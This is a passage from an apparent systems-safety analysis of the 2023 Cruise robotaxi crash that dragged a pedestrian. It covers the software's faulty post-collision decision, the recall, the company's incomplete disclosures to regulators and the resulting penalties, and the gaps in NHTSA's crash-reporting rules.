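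| 1.83 s | The car moves off, reaching 7.7 mph. | It has begun a pull-over. |
| 3.8 s | Her body resists the car's motion. | Traction control activates. |
| 5.8 s | The car is still dragging her. | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the system into a degraded state, which makes it stop. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest with a rear tyre on her legs. | It has no tracked pedestrian. |

Accounts differ on how the robotaxi first struck her. Exponent's review of the video found that she landed face down in the lane with one leg raised. Koopman, relying on what a remote operator told a Cruise interviewer, writes that the pedestrian was at least partly on the robotaxi's hood before it ran her over. Exponent's evidence is better because it comes from recordings, while the operator's account is known only from the interviewer's notes. But if the operator was right, Cruise later defined its defect too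 narrowly by limiting it to cases where a pedestrian was low on the ground.

### Why the software moved the car

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a person. It had stopped reliably classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this did not affect what the car did after hitting her.

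The software recorded a side impact because it had the woman's location wrong. It determined which side of the car an object had struck from the object's tracked position just before impact, as measured by lidar, which gauges distance with laser pulses. The car's own body blocked the lidar's view of everything but her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. After a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but for a side impact the software chose a milder response that Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

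The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have met that requirement by staying where it was. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not recognise the spot as an acceptable place to stop. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if either this error or the one about the collision had been corrected.

In the robotaxi's process model, to use the STAMP term, a side collision had occurred, nobody was under the car, and the car had not yet reached a safe place. Moving out of the lane would have been correct if this model had been accurate. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, just as investigators found none in the Williston car. Koopman calls such problems functional insufficiencies, in which a system does what its builders specified but the specification is inadequate for the situation.

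In Thomas's form, the unsafe control action is "the automated driving system provides the drive command while a person is under the car." The matching safety constraint is that the car must not move while a person is under it, but software can apply this rule only if it has detected the person. A stronger rule would be that after any collision that may have involved a person, the car must not move until somebody or something has established where that person is, so that missing information keeps the car stopped. Koopman's version of this stronger rule covers everyone nearby who is not in a vehicle, including anyone who might be under the car.

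Such a rule would also make a car wait in its lane after clipping a traffic cone, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Other drivers could run into the stopped car, or it could block a fire engine, whose crew might reasonably want it to move out of the lane instead.

Before the crash, San Francisco emergency crews had filed dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads or disrupting their work, according to Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response, though the redacted report gives no reason other than reaching a "minimal risk condition". This is the industry's term for the stable stop that an automated car makes when it cannot continue. Koopman warns that the name overstates the requirement, since the standard that defines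 it calls for only a stopped position that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least risky one available.

If he is right about the motive, the control structure above Cruise helps to explain the design. The city had no regulatory power over robotaxis, so its officials could only complain, and they mostly saw stranded cars. Cruise therefore got frequent feedback about cars that failed to move, but far less about cars that moved when they shouldn't have, which was rare. Designers who respond to the feedback they get can make the rarer error more likely without noticing.

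### Feedback from under the car

Several signals could have corrected the process model while the car was dragging her. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the moment of impact until the car came to rest, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The anti-lock brakes had activated when the front wheel ran over her, and traction control activated two seconds into the pull-over. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have known from the impact that something was wrong and would not have driven on without checking.

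The last of these signals ended the dragging, although the software did not connect it with a person. The software detected a mismatch between the left rear wheel and the others and treated it as a loss of driving ability. Otherwise, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that Cruise itself describes the stop in this state as gradual. The timing supports him, since the car took three more seconds to stop from no more than 7.7 mph.

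A sensor under the car would have detected the pedestrian directly. Koopman argues that the car did not need one in this crash, because the software could have avoided the dragging by recognising the pedestrian's legs in the side camera's image. He suspects that its training data did not include legs sticking out from under a vehicle. His argument is fair for this crash, but a side camera would not show a person lying entirely beneath the car. Recognising legs in an image also depends on engineers having foreseen that situation, whereas an under-car sensor only has to detect that something is there.

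A human could also have supplied the missing information. Contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona supported Cruise's cars only when a car requested help, and did not steer the cars or watch them continuously. This car requested help, and the contractors connected within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. According to notes that a Cruise employee took in interviews the following week, one operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already moving to the side.

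The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so the operators, who understood the situation better than the software did, had no time to intervene. When emergency crews later asked the centre to keep the car still, it did so, which suggests that a wait of perhaps ten seconds before the pull-over would have been enough. Koopman recommends such a wait after any collision. The remote link already existed, so adding the wait would mainly have required changing the order of the car's actions.

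### Four chances to avoid hitting her

Cruise argued that the Nissan's driver caused the crash and that no robotaxi could have been expected to foresee it. San Francisco police also put most of the blame on the driver. Koopman accepts that the driver behaved badly but finds several points at which the robotaxi might have avoided or softened the first impact.

The robotaxi could have slowed when the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk. Instead, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. California's vehicle code requires drivers to reduce speed when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Koopman thinks this rule applies even when the pedestrian is crossing against the light, but he says only that the car potentially broke it.

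If the robotaxi had held 5.5 mph while the pedestrian was in its lane, it would have been about 15 feet farther back, even if it had then reached its actual speed instantly. At 18 mph, a car covers 15 feet in a little over half a second, about as long as the software took to start braking after she landed. By this estimate, the robotaxi would have just about stopped in time without reacting any faster.

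The next opportunity came when she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The software was tracking both her and the Nissan and compared each of their paths with the robotaxi's, but Exponent found that it did not consider whether they might hit each other. Had it done so, the robotaxi could have started to slow almost two seconds before the Nissan struck her. Cruise employees called the idea of predicting what followed an "insane hypothetical." But a car can slow down near a likely collision without calculating where a person will land, which would indeed be hard.

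When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was 2.9 seconds and roughly 75 feet from striking her. Exponent calculated that a brake request 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, with 21.5 feet left, would have avoided contact. Software that responded within a second of the Nissan's impact would therefore have stopped the robotaxi with plenty of room. This makes it hard to accept Exponent's statement that the robotaxi's impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

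Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over one second to brake, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available. But a car takes longer to reach a pedestrian once it starts braking, so adding the two times overstates the difficulty of avoiding her. By Exponent's own calculation, a driver who reacted in two seconds, leaving 0.9 seconds to brake, would have just missed her, while one who took two and a half seconds would have hit her. Exponent's conclusion probably holds for most drivers, though by a smaller margin than adding the times implies.

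The final opportunity came when she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Braking then would have required an instant response, with no time to identify the object or rule out a false alarm. Koopman concedes that some delay is unavoidable in practice and that a car that brakes for every doubtful object is also a hazard. He argues more convincingly that even a slightly quicker response would have reduced her injuries. The car took about half a second to respond, and braking slowed it by only half a mile an hour before contact.

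Koopman also objects that Exponent shifts its standard of comparison. Exponent treats the robotaxi as a highly capable machine when it accelerates toward a pedestrian because it predicts a clear road. But when the car fails to anticipate a collision a few feet away, Exponent compares it with an ordinary human, who could not have reacted in time. The criticism is sound and matters for how regulators should judge such cars, because it is inconsistent for a company that claims its robotaxis react faster than humans to use human reaction times as a defence.

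### What the external reports left out

Quinn Emanuel wrote that its report did not address the safety of Cruise's cars or the company's safety processes, and left these to people with technical expertise. Exponent had that expertise, but wrote that reviewing Cruise's safety systems, culture and technology was beyond the scope of its work. It also lacked the time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. The two reports explain the crash but do not recommend how to engineer a safer robotaxi, and Koopman wrote his papers partly to make such recommendations.

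Besides the waiting rule, he recommends that developers use formal hazard analysis to decide which rare situations to handle, without letting their own sense of what is plausible override it. A designer who cannot predict a pedestrian's path after another car hits her should still have to reduce the risk in some way. He also wants cars to account for people the software has stopped tracking. The robotaxi's sensors had followed this woman for more than half a minute and recorded the Nissan hitting her, so her disappearance from the software's list of objects was a reason for caution.

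An analyst using STPA would start instead from the command to pull over and ask when it would be dangerous. One obvious answer is when a person is under the car, and an analyst could think of that without foreseeing the particular collision that put the person there. This is easy to say after the crash, and no published document shows whether Cruise's engineers had asked the question. Koopman notes that Cruise may have identified the risk and accepted it, or may never have listed it. CAST's third step would try to find out which, because a missed hazard calls for better analysis, while an accepted one raises the question of who had the authority to accept it and what they knew.

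Koopman also found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash, and responders arrived within eight. Although the remote operators had seen a pedestrian hit, Cruise's incident team first rated the crash a minor collision and did not raise it to the most serious level until two hours after the crash. The company abandoned its written plan for such incidents because, one employee said, it was too manual. Koopman recommends scripted handovers between the remote staff and the incident team, and regular drills that include the contractors.

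Because of the same weakness, Cruise's leadership did not learn until the following morning that the car had moved after hitting someone, although the remote operators already knew. By then the company had begun to give its own version of events, and it later lost its California permits because it had not told regulators plainly about the dragging. Cruise also kept its fleet on the road after the crash. Koopman thinks it should have paused operations, which would have let it concentrate on finding and correcting the failures behind the crash and might have given it more credibility with regulators.

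Koopman's most far-reaching recommendation is that developers should reconsider running unfinished technology without a safety driver. California had permitted Cruise to do so, but he argues that the many earlier incidents with emergency crews were a warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. Human supervision is not a dependable safeguard, as the Autopilot crashes show, and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver on board. But in the Cruise crash, although preventing the first impact would have required a vigilant driver, the bump of a wheel running over a person would probably have alerted even an inattentive one in time to keep the car from moving off.

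Koopman draws no control structure and says little about what the regulators could have done differently. He also acknowledges limits in his evidence. He worked from a redacted report that Cruise had paid for, and the investigators who wrote it interviewed no regulators and few contractors. He advises readers to assume that it presents the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible. That makes the findings against the car more credible, since the company had good reason to leave them out.

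### The recall of 950 robotaxis

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) is dated 2 November, a month after the crash. The official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), followed on 7 November. The recall covered 950 units of Cruise's driverless software, all of which had the defect. Cruise located the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, for example when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path.

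Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to see how the error might recur. It paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits. By the time of the recall, Cruise had updated its supervised test cars, and it promised to update the driverless ones before they returned to service. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October.

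As a control action, this recall was much simpler than Tesla's. Cruise or General Motors owned every car, so there were no customers to notify, no settings for them to switch off, and no drivers with outdated expectations. The fleet could also stay parked until the repair was in place, whereas Tesla could hardly have asked two million households to stop driving their cars.

Cruise described the repair only as an update to the collision detection subsystem, and the form gives the cause of the defect as "not reported". The form mentions neither the mislabelled map nor any rule about waiting for a remote operator. Replaying the recorded crash could show that the new software classified this collision correctly, but not how the car would behave after a collision that its sensors misread in some other way. A rule that kept the car still whenever the software could not account for a person would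 have covered those cases too, but the published description does not say whether the update included one.

The recall also did not address the car's behaviour before the impact, which a separate federal investigation covered. NHTSA had opened it on 16 October 2023 to find out whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians in the road, after two crash reports and two public accounts of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from its defects office, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five were collisions, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person.

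Five collisions in more than a thousand conflicts may mean the software usually avoided people, but the summary omits how close the other encounters were and how a human driver would have done in them. A car that speeds up toward someone in a crosswalk and brakes at the last moment would also count as having taken avoiding action. NHTSA closed the investigation on 14 January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had gone out of business. It made no finding on whether the software had been careful enough around pedestrians before a collision.

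## What Cruise told the regulators after the crash

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. It did so because of the car's behaviour and because Cruise had not told the DMV that the car moved off with the pedestrian beneath it.

The main source on those three weeks is the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm the day after the suspension. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they did not interview any regulators. Koopman's two papers also criticise how the company responded. Neither Koopman nor Quinn Emanuel uses STAMP, so the account below, which treats the company and its regulators as a control loop, is an interpretation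 of their evidence.

In that loop, the regulators are the controllers. They need to know how the cars behave to use their powers well, and after a crash most of that feedback comes from the company, because it holds the car's recordings. On 17 August, a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck and collided with it. Koopman writes that the DMV then restricted the number of Cruise cars on the road, which is one of its control actions. On 3 October, the morning after the pedestrian crash, the department's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss letting the fleet grow.

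### Who knew about the dragging

Contractors were the first to know about the car's movement. Remote operators in Arizona had seen it, and a support contractor who reached the street that evening took more than 100 photos and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood along the car's path. He was told to bring in his phone instead of posting the images to the usual channel, and he thought this was to protect the pedestrian's privacy. The images reached Cruise's incident database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database during the day, but the logs do not show whether any of them looked at the images.

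Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Cruise a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and throwing her into the robotaxi's path, but not what the robotaxi did after it stopped. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi alone, and the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Managers had proof that the public account was wrong, and they spent most of the night trying to correct it. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a line telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". This was false, but Quinn Emanuel found that the team did not know that yet.

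A 45-second recording from nine cameras, showing the car dragging the pedestrian, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Nobody at Cruise knew, because the system notified staff only at 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all of the car's data. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, had been looking through data from the remote assistance centre, and at 3:45 a.m. he posted in the crisis channel, which had 77 employees in it, that the car had driven on after stopping. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, and Wood replied that he believed so.

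The car's movement after the impact came up at a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m. and again at a meeting of senior leaders at 6:45. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, discussed with the other leaders whether to correct the press statement. One participant recalled that they left it unchanged because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. The vice president for communications later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". His staff kept showing reporters a video that ended at the impact and repeated the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon. They did not drop the line until 13 October, when a lawyer objected.

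### Five conversations on 3 October

Cruise spoke to five sets of officials that day. It planned to play the 45-second recording, which Quinn Emanuel calls the Full Video, and then answer questions. Nobody from Cruise planned to bring up the dragging before the officials did.

| Time | Audience | What Cruise showed or said | What happened about the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | Wood played the full video twice over a poor connection. | By Cruise's account, the mayor's adviser noticed that the car moved again but did not ask about it. |
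| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Wood played the video two or three times, but the picture kept freezing or blacking out. | Nobody mentioned it. |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Wood played a video. The two sides disagree about which one and how much of it. | Nobody mentioned it. |
| About 12:30 p.m. | Public Utilities Commission | An employee telephoned an analyst and spoke from prepared notes. He says he offered to show the video, and she says he did not. | He did not mention it. |
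| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire departments | Wood played the full video, as many as six times, with no connection problems. | Officials noticed the movement and asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it. |

In an email before the meeting, NHTSA came close to asking why the car had moved. The agency asked how the car had been controlled before and after the impact, and whether the car or the remote staff could tell that someone was trapped. Cruise's team prepared for the question about the movement, which the deputy general counsel considered the "Biggest issue candidly", according to notes from the preparation. Wood had an answer ready but never gave it, because the officials had not seen the part of the video that would have prompted the question. Two interviewees said he paused the video after the impact to take questions and did not restart it.

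During that meeting, somebody remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether Wood or a NHTSA official said it first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, when fire crews wanted the car kept still. But nobody from Cruise added that the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath. Three weeks later, several of them worried in messages about how the remark would look. Cruise sent NHTSA the full recording at 1:40 p.m., so the agency could have learned of the dragging that day.

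The DMV did not get a copy. That morning, Cruise's head of government affairs had emailed the department's director a summary of the crash that omitted the movement, as did the talking points for the meeting. The chief legal officer, who attended in person with the director, told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging at the time.

The DMV later wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting remembered playing the full video, although one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer but could not determine whether the full video had been played. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played all of it and that connection problems probably hid the end. This is plausible, because the video had cut out at the same point when Cruise showed it to NHTSA an hour earlier. If that happened again,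 both sides could be honestly describing what they remember.

After the DMV meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that her bigger concern was that no regulator had realised the car moved after running over the pedestrian, according to messages reproduced in the Quinn Emanuel report. Two interviewees said that someone at the meeting expressed relief that the DMV had not asked about it, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

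The meeting with the city showed that people could understand the crash from the recording if it played properly and they watched to the end. Two of the four Cruise employees there were seeing the recording for the first time, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning". The city officials understood the crash best but had no power to regulate robotaxis.

### The written record

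Cruise's written reports also omitted the dragging. Under the federal Standing General Order, Cruise had to describe the crash to NHTSA within a day and update the account later. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. The deputy general counsel, who did know, and a communications director approved it. Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending the agency a video that showed the dragging.

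Before Cruise filed the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the crash, particularly about the pedestrian. An employee who dealt with the police said there was none. He meant that he had no news of her medical condition, but the paralegal thought he meant that there was nothing new at all. Cruise then stated in the ten-day report that there were no updates. Of the three crash reports, only the 30-day one, filed on 3 November, mentioned the dragging. Cruise included it after General Motors pressed for a fuller account. Cruise had described the dragging in its recall report the day before.

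Quinn Emanuel mainly blames poor supervision for the problems with these reports, since the lawyers left too much to a paralegal. Koopman objects that this gives too little weight to the messages in which senior staff approved the first report. He is right about the first report, but the ten-day report resulted from a misunderstanding that a second reader could have caught.

The Public Utilities Commission asked Cruise for information on 5 October and gave it 14 days to reply. Cruise replied on the last day, as it usually did. In its written answer, Cruise described the car pulling out of its lane but did not say that the car had dragged anyone, although the enclosed video showed this.

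On 10 October, the DMV asked for complete footage from all nine cameras. Three days later, Cruise showed it a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, which left out the low front views that showed the impact and the movement most clearly. An official asked where the nine-camera version was, which suggests that the DMV had seen at least part of one on 3 October. Cruise uploaded the 45-second recording that afternoon. On 16 October, officials from the DMV and the Highway Patrol told Cruise that it had misled them.

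### Why the regulators did not find out for themselves

NHTSA had the recording about 16 hours after the crash, and the city agencies saw it two hours later. The two state agencies that issued Cruise's permits received copies much later, the DMV on 13 October and the Public Utilities Commission on 19 October. The DMV wrote in its suspension order that it had learned of the movement from another government agency. By then the dragging was public, because the president of the city's Board of Supervisors had told a reporter about it and *Forbes* had published his account on 6 October.

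A regulator with the power to demand data still has to know what to ask for. After the meeting on 3 October, the DMV's process model, in STAMP terms, was of a car that had braked, hit someone and stopped, which gave officials no reason to ask about a second movement. A Cruise director maintained that NHTSA could have asked questions at the meeting or after it received the video. That argument is partly fair in NHTSA's case, since the agency had the recording for more than a week before it raised the movement with Cruise, but it is not fair in the DMV's.

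A gap in the rules made the DMV more dependent on Cruise for information. California's collision form has space for a written description of what happened, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars operating under a testing permit. This car was operating under a permit for deployment to the public. If Cruise was right, the DMV received less written feedback about collisions involving cars approved for public service than about those involving cars still in testing.

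At Williston, regulators relied on Tesla to decode the car's records. Anyone who watched the full San Francisco recording could see the movement without any decoding, but Cruise still controlled who received the recording, when they got it and whether anyone explained it.

### Why it seemed reasonable inside Cruise

Quinn Emanuel attributes the failure to poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators, and a misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the government and the public. The evidence supports each of these, but they are mostly judgments of Cruise's conduct, whereas CAST's third step is to explain why the choices looked sensible to the people who made them.

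The order in which Cruise learned the facts explains much of what it told the regulators. Its government affairs team wrote a first summary of the crash by 12:24 a.m., more than three hours before Wood's message. The best evidence at that point showed that a human driver had caused the collision and that the press reports were wrong. By the time Cruise learned of the dragging, it had already settled on that account and was defending it. The chief legal officer later told Vogt that the people giving the briefings had probably still been "in the mode from the previous evening".

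Playing the video and waiting for questions was also how Cruise normally briefed regulators, and the feedback on 3 October suggested it had worked. At the end of the NHTSA meeting, officials thanked the team and said the video was worth a thousand words, apparently referring to the part they had seen.

More than 200 employees passed through the online crisis room, but none was responsible for making sure that every regulator heard the same complete account. Wood was the only person who attended all four video briefings. As an engineer, he could reasonably have expected the lawyers and government affairs staff beside him to decide what had to be disclosed, while they relied on the video he was playing. Each side left disclosure to the other, much as the driver and the software each left braking to the other in the fire-engine example. Some of the staff who briefed officials had not been told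 about the dragging.

Cruise was also under pressure because it was trying to expand and was getting more press coverage than after any earlier incident. Senior staff wrote to each other that they were "under siege". Telling reporters about the dragging would have started a second round of stories while the company was trying to end the first.

These reasons explain the early press statement, the plan for the meetings and the ten-day report. They do not explain why people who knew about the dragging stayed silent when they could see that the regulators did not know. The deputy general counsel had called the dragging the biggest issue, but she did not raise it at the DMV meeting. She may have assumed that the DMV would get the recording and ask about it later, as a colleague expected NHTSA to do. But nobody at Cruise sent the DMV the recording that day or called to tell it about the dragging.

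Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators. It reasoned that Cruise probably would not have sent the full video to NHTSA and discussed the dragging with the city if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. This is a good argument against a plan to conceal the dragging, but a weaker one against the possibility that employees noticed an official's misunderstanding and found it convenient not to correct it. Quinn Emanuel acknowledged evidence that two senior employees felt relieved, but said this did not prove they had intended to deceive. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it had not heard the regulators' account.

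Koopman is less interested in motives. He describes a common industry attitude of not volunteering information that regulators haven't asked for. This can avoid a bad news cycle, but in this case it did Cruise far more harm than one would have. He says a company should tell people as soon as it realises they have been given an incomplete account, and then correct it fully. He also suggests having someone with no stake in the company's version of events handle crisis communications.

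He also notes that on the first night, rescuers had probably worked out from the scene that the car had dragged her but may not have known about the Nissan, while Cruise's managers knew about the Nissan but not the dragging. Cruise's contractors were at the scene with the rescuers, so a single conversation relayed to the managers could have corrected both accounts before anyone published a statement.

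### The suspension

The DMV gave two legal grounds for its order. The crash raised doubts about whether Cruise's cars could respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise's omission made it harder for the department to judge their safety. The order took effect at once, though Cruise could still test cars with a human driver. To get its permits back, the company would have to supply an analysis of the crash, evidence that its changes worked, and an explanation of why it had not shared complete footage at first.

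Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a response to the DMV feeling duped than to the crash itself. That would not make the suspension wrong, because the DMV had to judge whether several hundred cars were safe largely from what Cruise told it. Once it could not rely on Cruise's account of the worst crash in the company's history, it had little basis for leaving the permits in place.

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff raised the question of grounding the fleet until they had a fix, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Cruise's driverless cars therefore kept running for more than three weeks with software that could drag a trapped person in the same way. The delay also mattered because the DMV could have overruled that decision the same week if it had understood the crash on 3 October.

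All of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations concern Cruise, since the firm was not asked to examine the regulators. They include a small regulatory team that reports to the chief executive, and approval of every crash report by both a senior safety officer or engineer and a regulatory lawyer. A CAST analysis would also make recommendations for the regulators. California could require companies to submit the complete recording after any collision that injures someone, along with a written account of everything the car did until rescuers released it. The agencies could also agree to share these recordings, so that it would matter less which agency a company showed them to.

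### Penalties and the end of the service

Eleven employees involved in the briefings left Cruise, Vogt resigned, and in December 2023 the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. The pedestrian's settlement was reportedly worth $8 million to $12 million, according to Koopman.

The Public Utilities Commission opened sanctions proceedings on 1 December 2023, accusing Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and of misleading the public about it. In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to report more fully on collisions and on stops in which a car ends its trip early. The commission approved a settlement that June with a penalty of $112,500.

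On 30 September 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order under which Cruise paid $1.5 million for filing incomplete crash reports and accepted closer federal oversight. In November, the US Attorney's office in San Francisco announced a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to agreed terms. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

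The admission goes further than the findings of Quinn Emanuel, which saw too little evidence to say that anyone set out to mislead the regulators. Companies sign such agreements partly to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove what any particular employee intended. It also covers the report to NHTSA, not what happened in the DMV meeting. But Cruise had a strong interest in the milder account and gave it up when prosecutors challenged it.

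Cruise returned to several cities in 2024 with human drivers behind the wheel, but it never resumed driverless passenger service. On 10 December 2024, General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since buying Cruise in 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and did not blame the crash. The suspension probably contributed to the decision, since Cruise had spent more than a year rebuilding while Waymo expanded.

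The three government penalties add up to $2,112,500, roughly a quarter of the lowest reported figure for the pedestrian's settlement. A company of Cruise's size could have paid such fines many times over. Losing its permits did far more damage, and the DMV could take them away only after it learned what the car had done.

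## Crash reporting to the US federal regulator: what NHTSA can and cannot see

The incomplete crash reports that cost Cruise $1.5 million were filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order. In STAMP terms, the order is a feedback channel from the car to the company and from the company to the regulator.

There seems to be no published STAMP or CAST analysis of crash reporting to NHTSA. The NTSB has examined this reporting during a crash investigation, and outside researchers have rechecked two sets of safety figures that came from Tesla's data. None of this work uses STAMP or CAST, so the account of controllers and feedback below is an interpretation of its findings.

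### Who must report, and what

NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) on 29 June 2021. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the agency served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers. Only the companies that NHTSA names, not drivers, have to report crashes.

NHTSA has since changed the deadlines twice:

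| Type of crash | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| An airbag deploys, with none of the above | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days for ADS, no report for Level 2 |
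| Lesser crash of a car with an ADS | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with some minor crashes exempt |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, applies to a crash if the system was on, or the driver tried to turn it on and it did not engage, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The order also covers crashes in which the car touched nothing, if someone alleges that its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's collision.

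The reporting period starts when the company has "notice" of the crash, which NHTSA defines as information from any source and in any form, such as a news story, a lawsuit or a signal from the car, whether or not the company has verified it. The report form has fields for how the company found out, how serious the injuries were, what the car was doing before the crash, whether it was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and a narrative. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

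In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept these requirements unchanged and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation. It also asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must approve paperwork that federal agencies impose, to reapprove the data collection. NHTSA's feedback therefore depends partly on OMB, a controller above it.

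### Two crashes that Ford did not know about

A company can only report crashes it knows about. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stopped car in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second car, killing the drivers of both cars it struck or pushed into. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving but requires drivers to watch the road.

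The NTSB found that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. A state police officer had asked an NTSB investigator whether the board had any experience with BlueCruise. Ford reported both crashes to NHTSA once it knew about them.

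Ford's cars sent it data on BlueCruise use and on crashes, but no single source covered both. One telematics programme, which collects data over the mobile network, recorded when drivers used BlueCruise, but its record of the San Antonio trip stopped five and a half minutes before the crash. A second programme, which takes a random sample of cars, recorded the same trip until six seconds before impact, including two alerts telling the driver to look at the road. Neither programme transmits whether the airbags have deployed. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency-call feature did send data on the airbags and seat belts, but it was not designed to include whether BlueCruise was on.

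In CAST's third step, an analyst would ask why this seemed reasonable at Ford. According to the NTSB, Ford never intended its main telematics programme to be used for reporting under the order. Engineers who wanted to know how drivers used BlueCruise would have had little need for an airbag signal. The order also gave Ford no reason to add one, because it requires companies to report the crashes they learn about but not to look for them.

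Federal rules for event data recorders do not require a car to record whether a Level 2 system was on, and the NTSB needed Ford's help to find out. Ford had to get a special tool from the supplier of its driver-monitoring system. A police officer at an ordinary crash would have no such help, so the crash report might never mention the automation.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* recommends that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of any reportable crash. It also recommends that event data recorders log when the system was available, when it was on and what alerts it gave. Consumer Reports (2026) proposes instead that any manufacturer technically able to receive such data be required to identify and report crashes. That could cover cars already on the road, while the NTSB's proposal would apply only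 to new ones.

NHTSA adopted neither idea in its May 2026 notice. It replied that the term "notice" already covers far more than telematics, and that it also checks police reports, news stories and complaints for unreported crashes. But these sources are little help if none of them connects the crash with the system. Owners' complaints, for example, had revealed very few of the crashes in the second Autopilot investigation.

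### Why Tesla files most of the reports

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine other carmakers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla had learned of the crash through telematics in 83 per cent of its reports. The NTSB concluded from these differences, and from the delays at Ford, that the database probably does not show the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

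The conclusion is sound, but telematics does not explain the whole difference. The NTSB's percentages imply that Tesla learned of roughly 415 crashes in other ways, such as complaints and news stories. All other companies combined filed only about 320 reports that did not come from telematics. Tesla would therefore still be ahead even if its cars sent no data. This may be because its customers drive more miles with the system on, its crashes get more publicity, or its cars crash more often, but the counts cannot show which.

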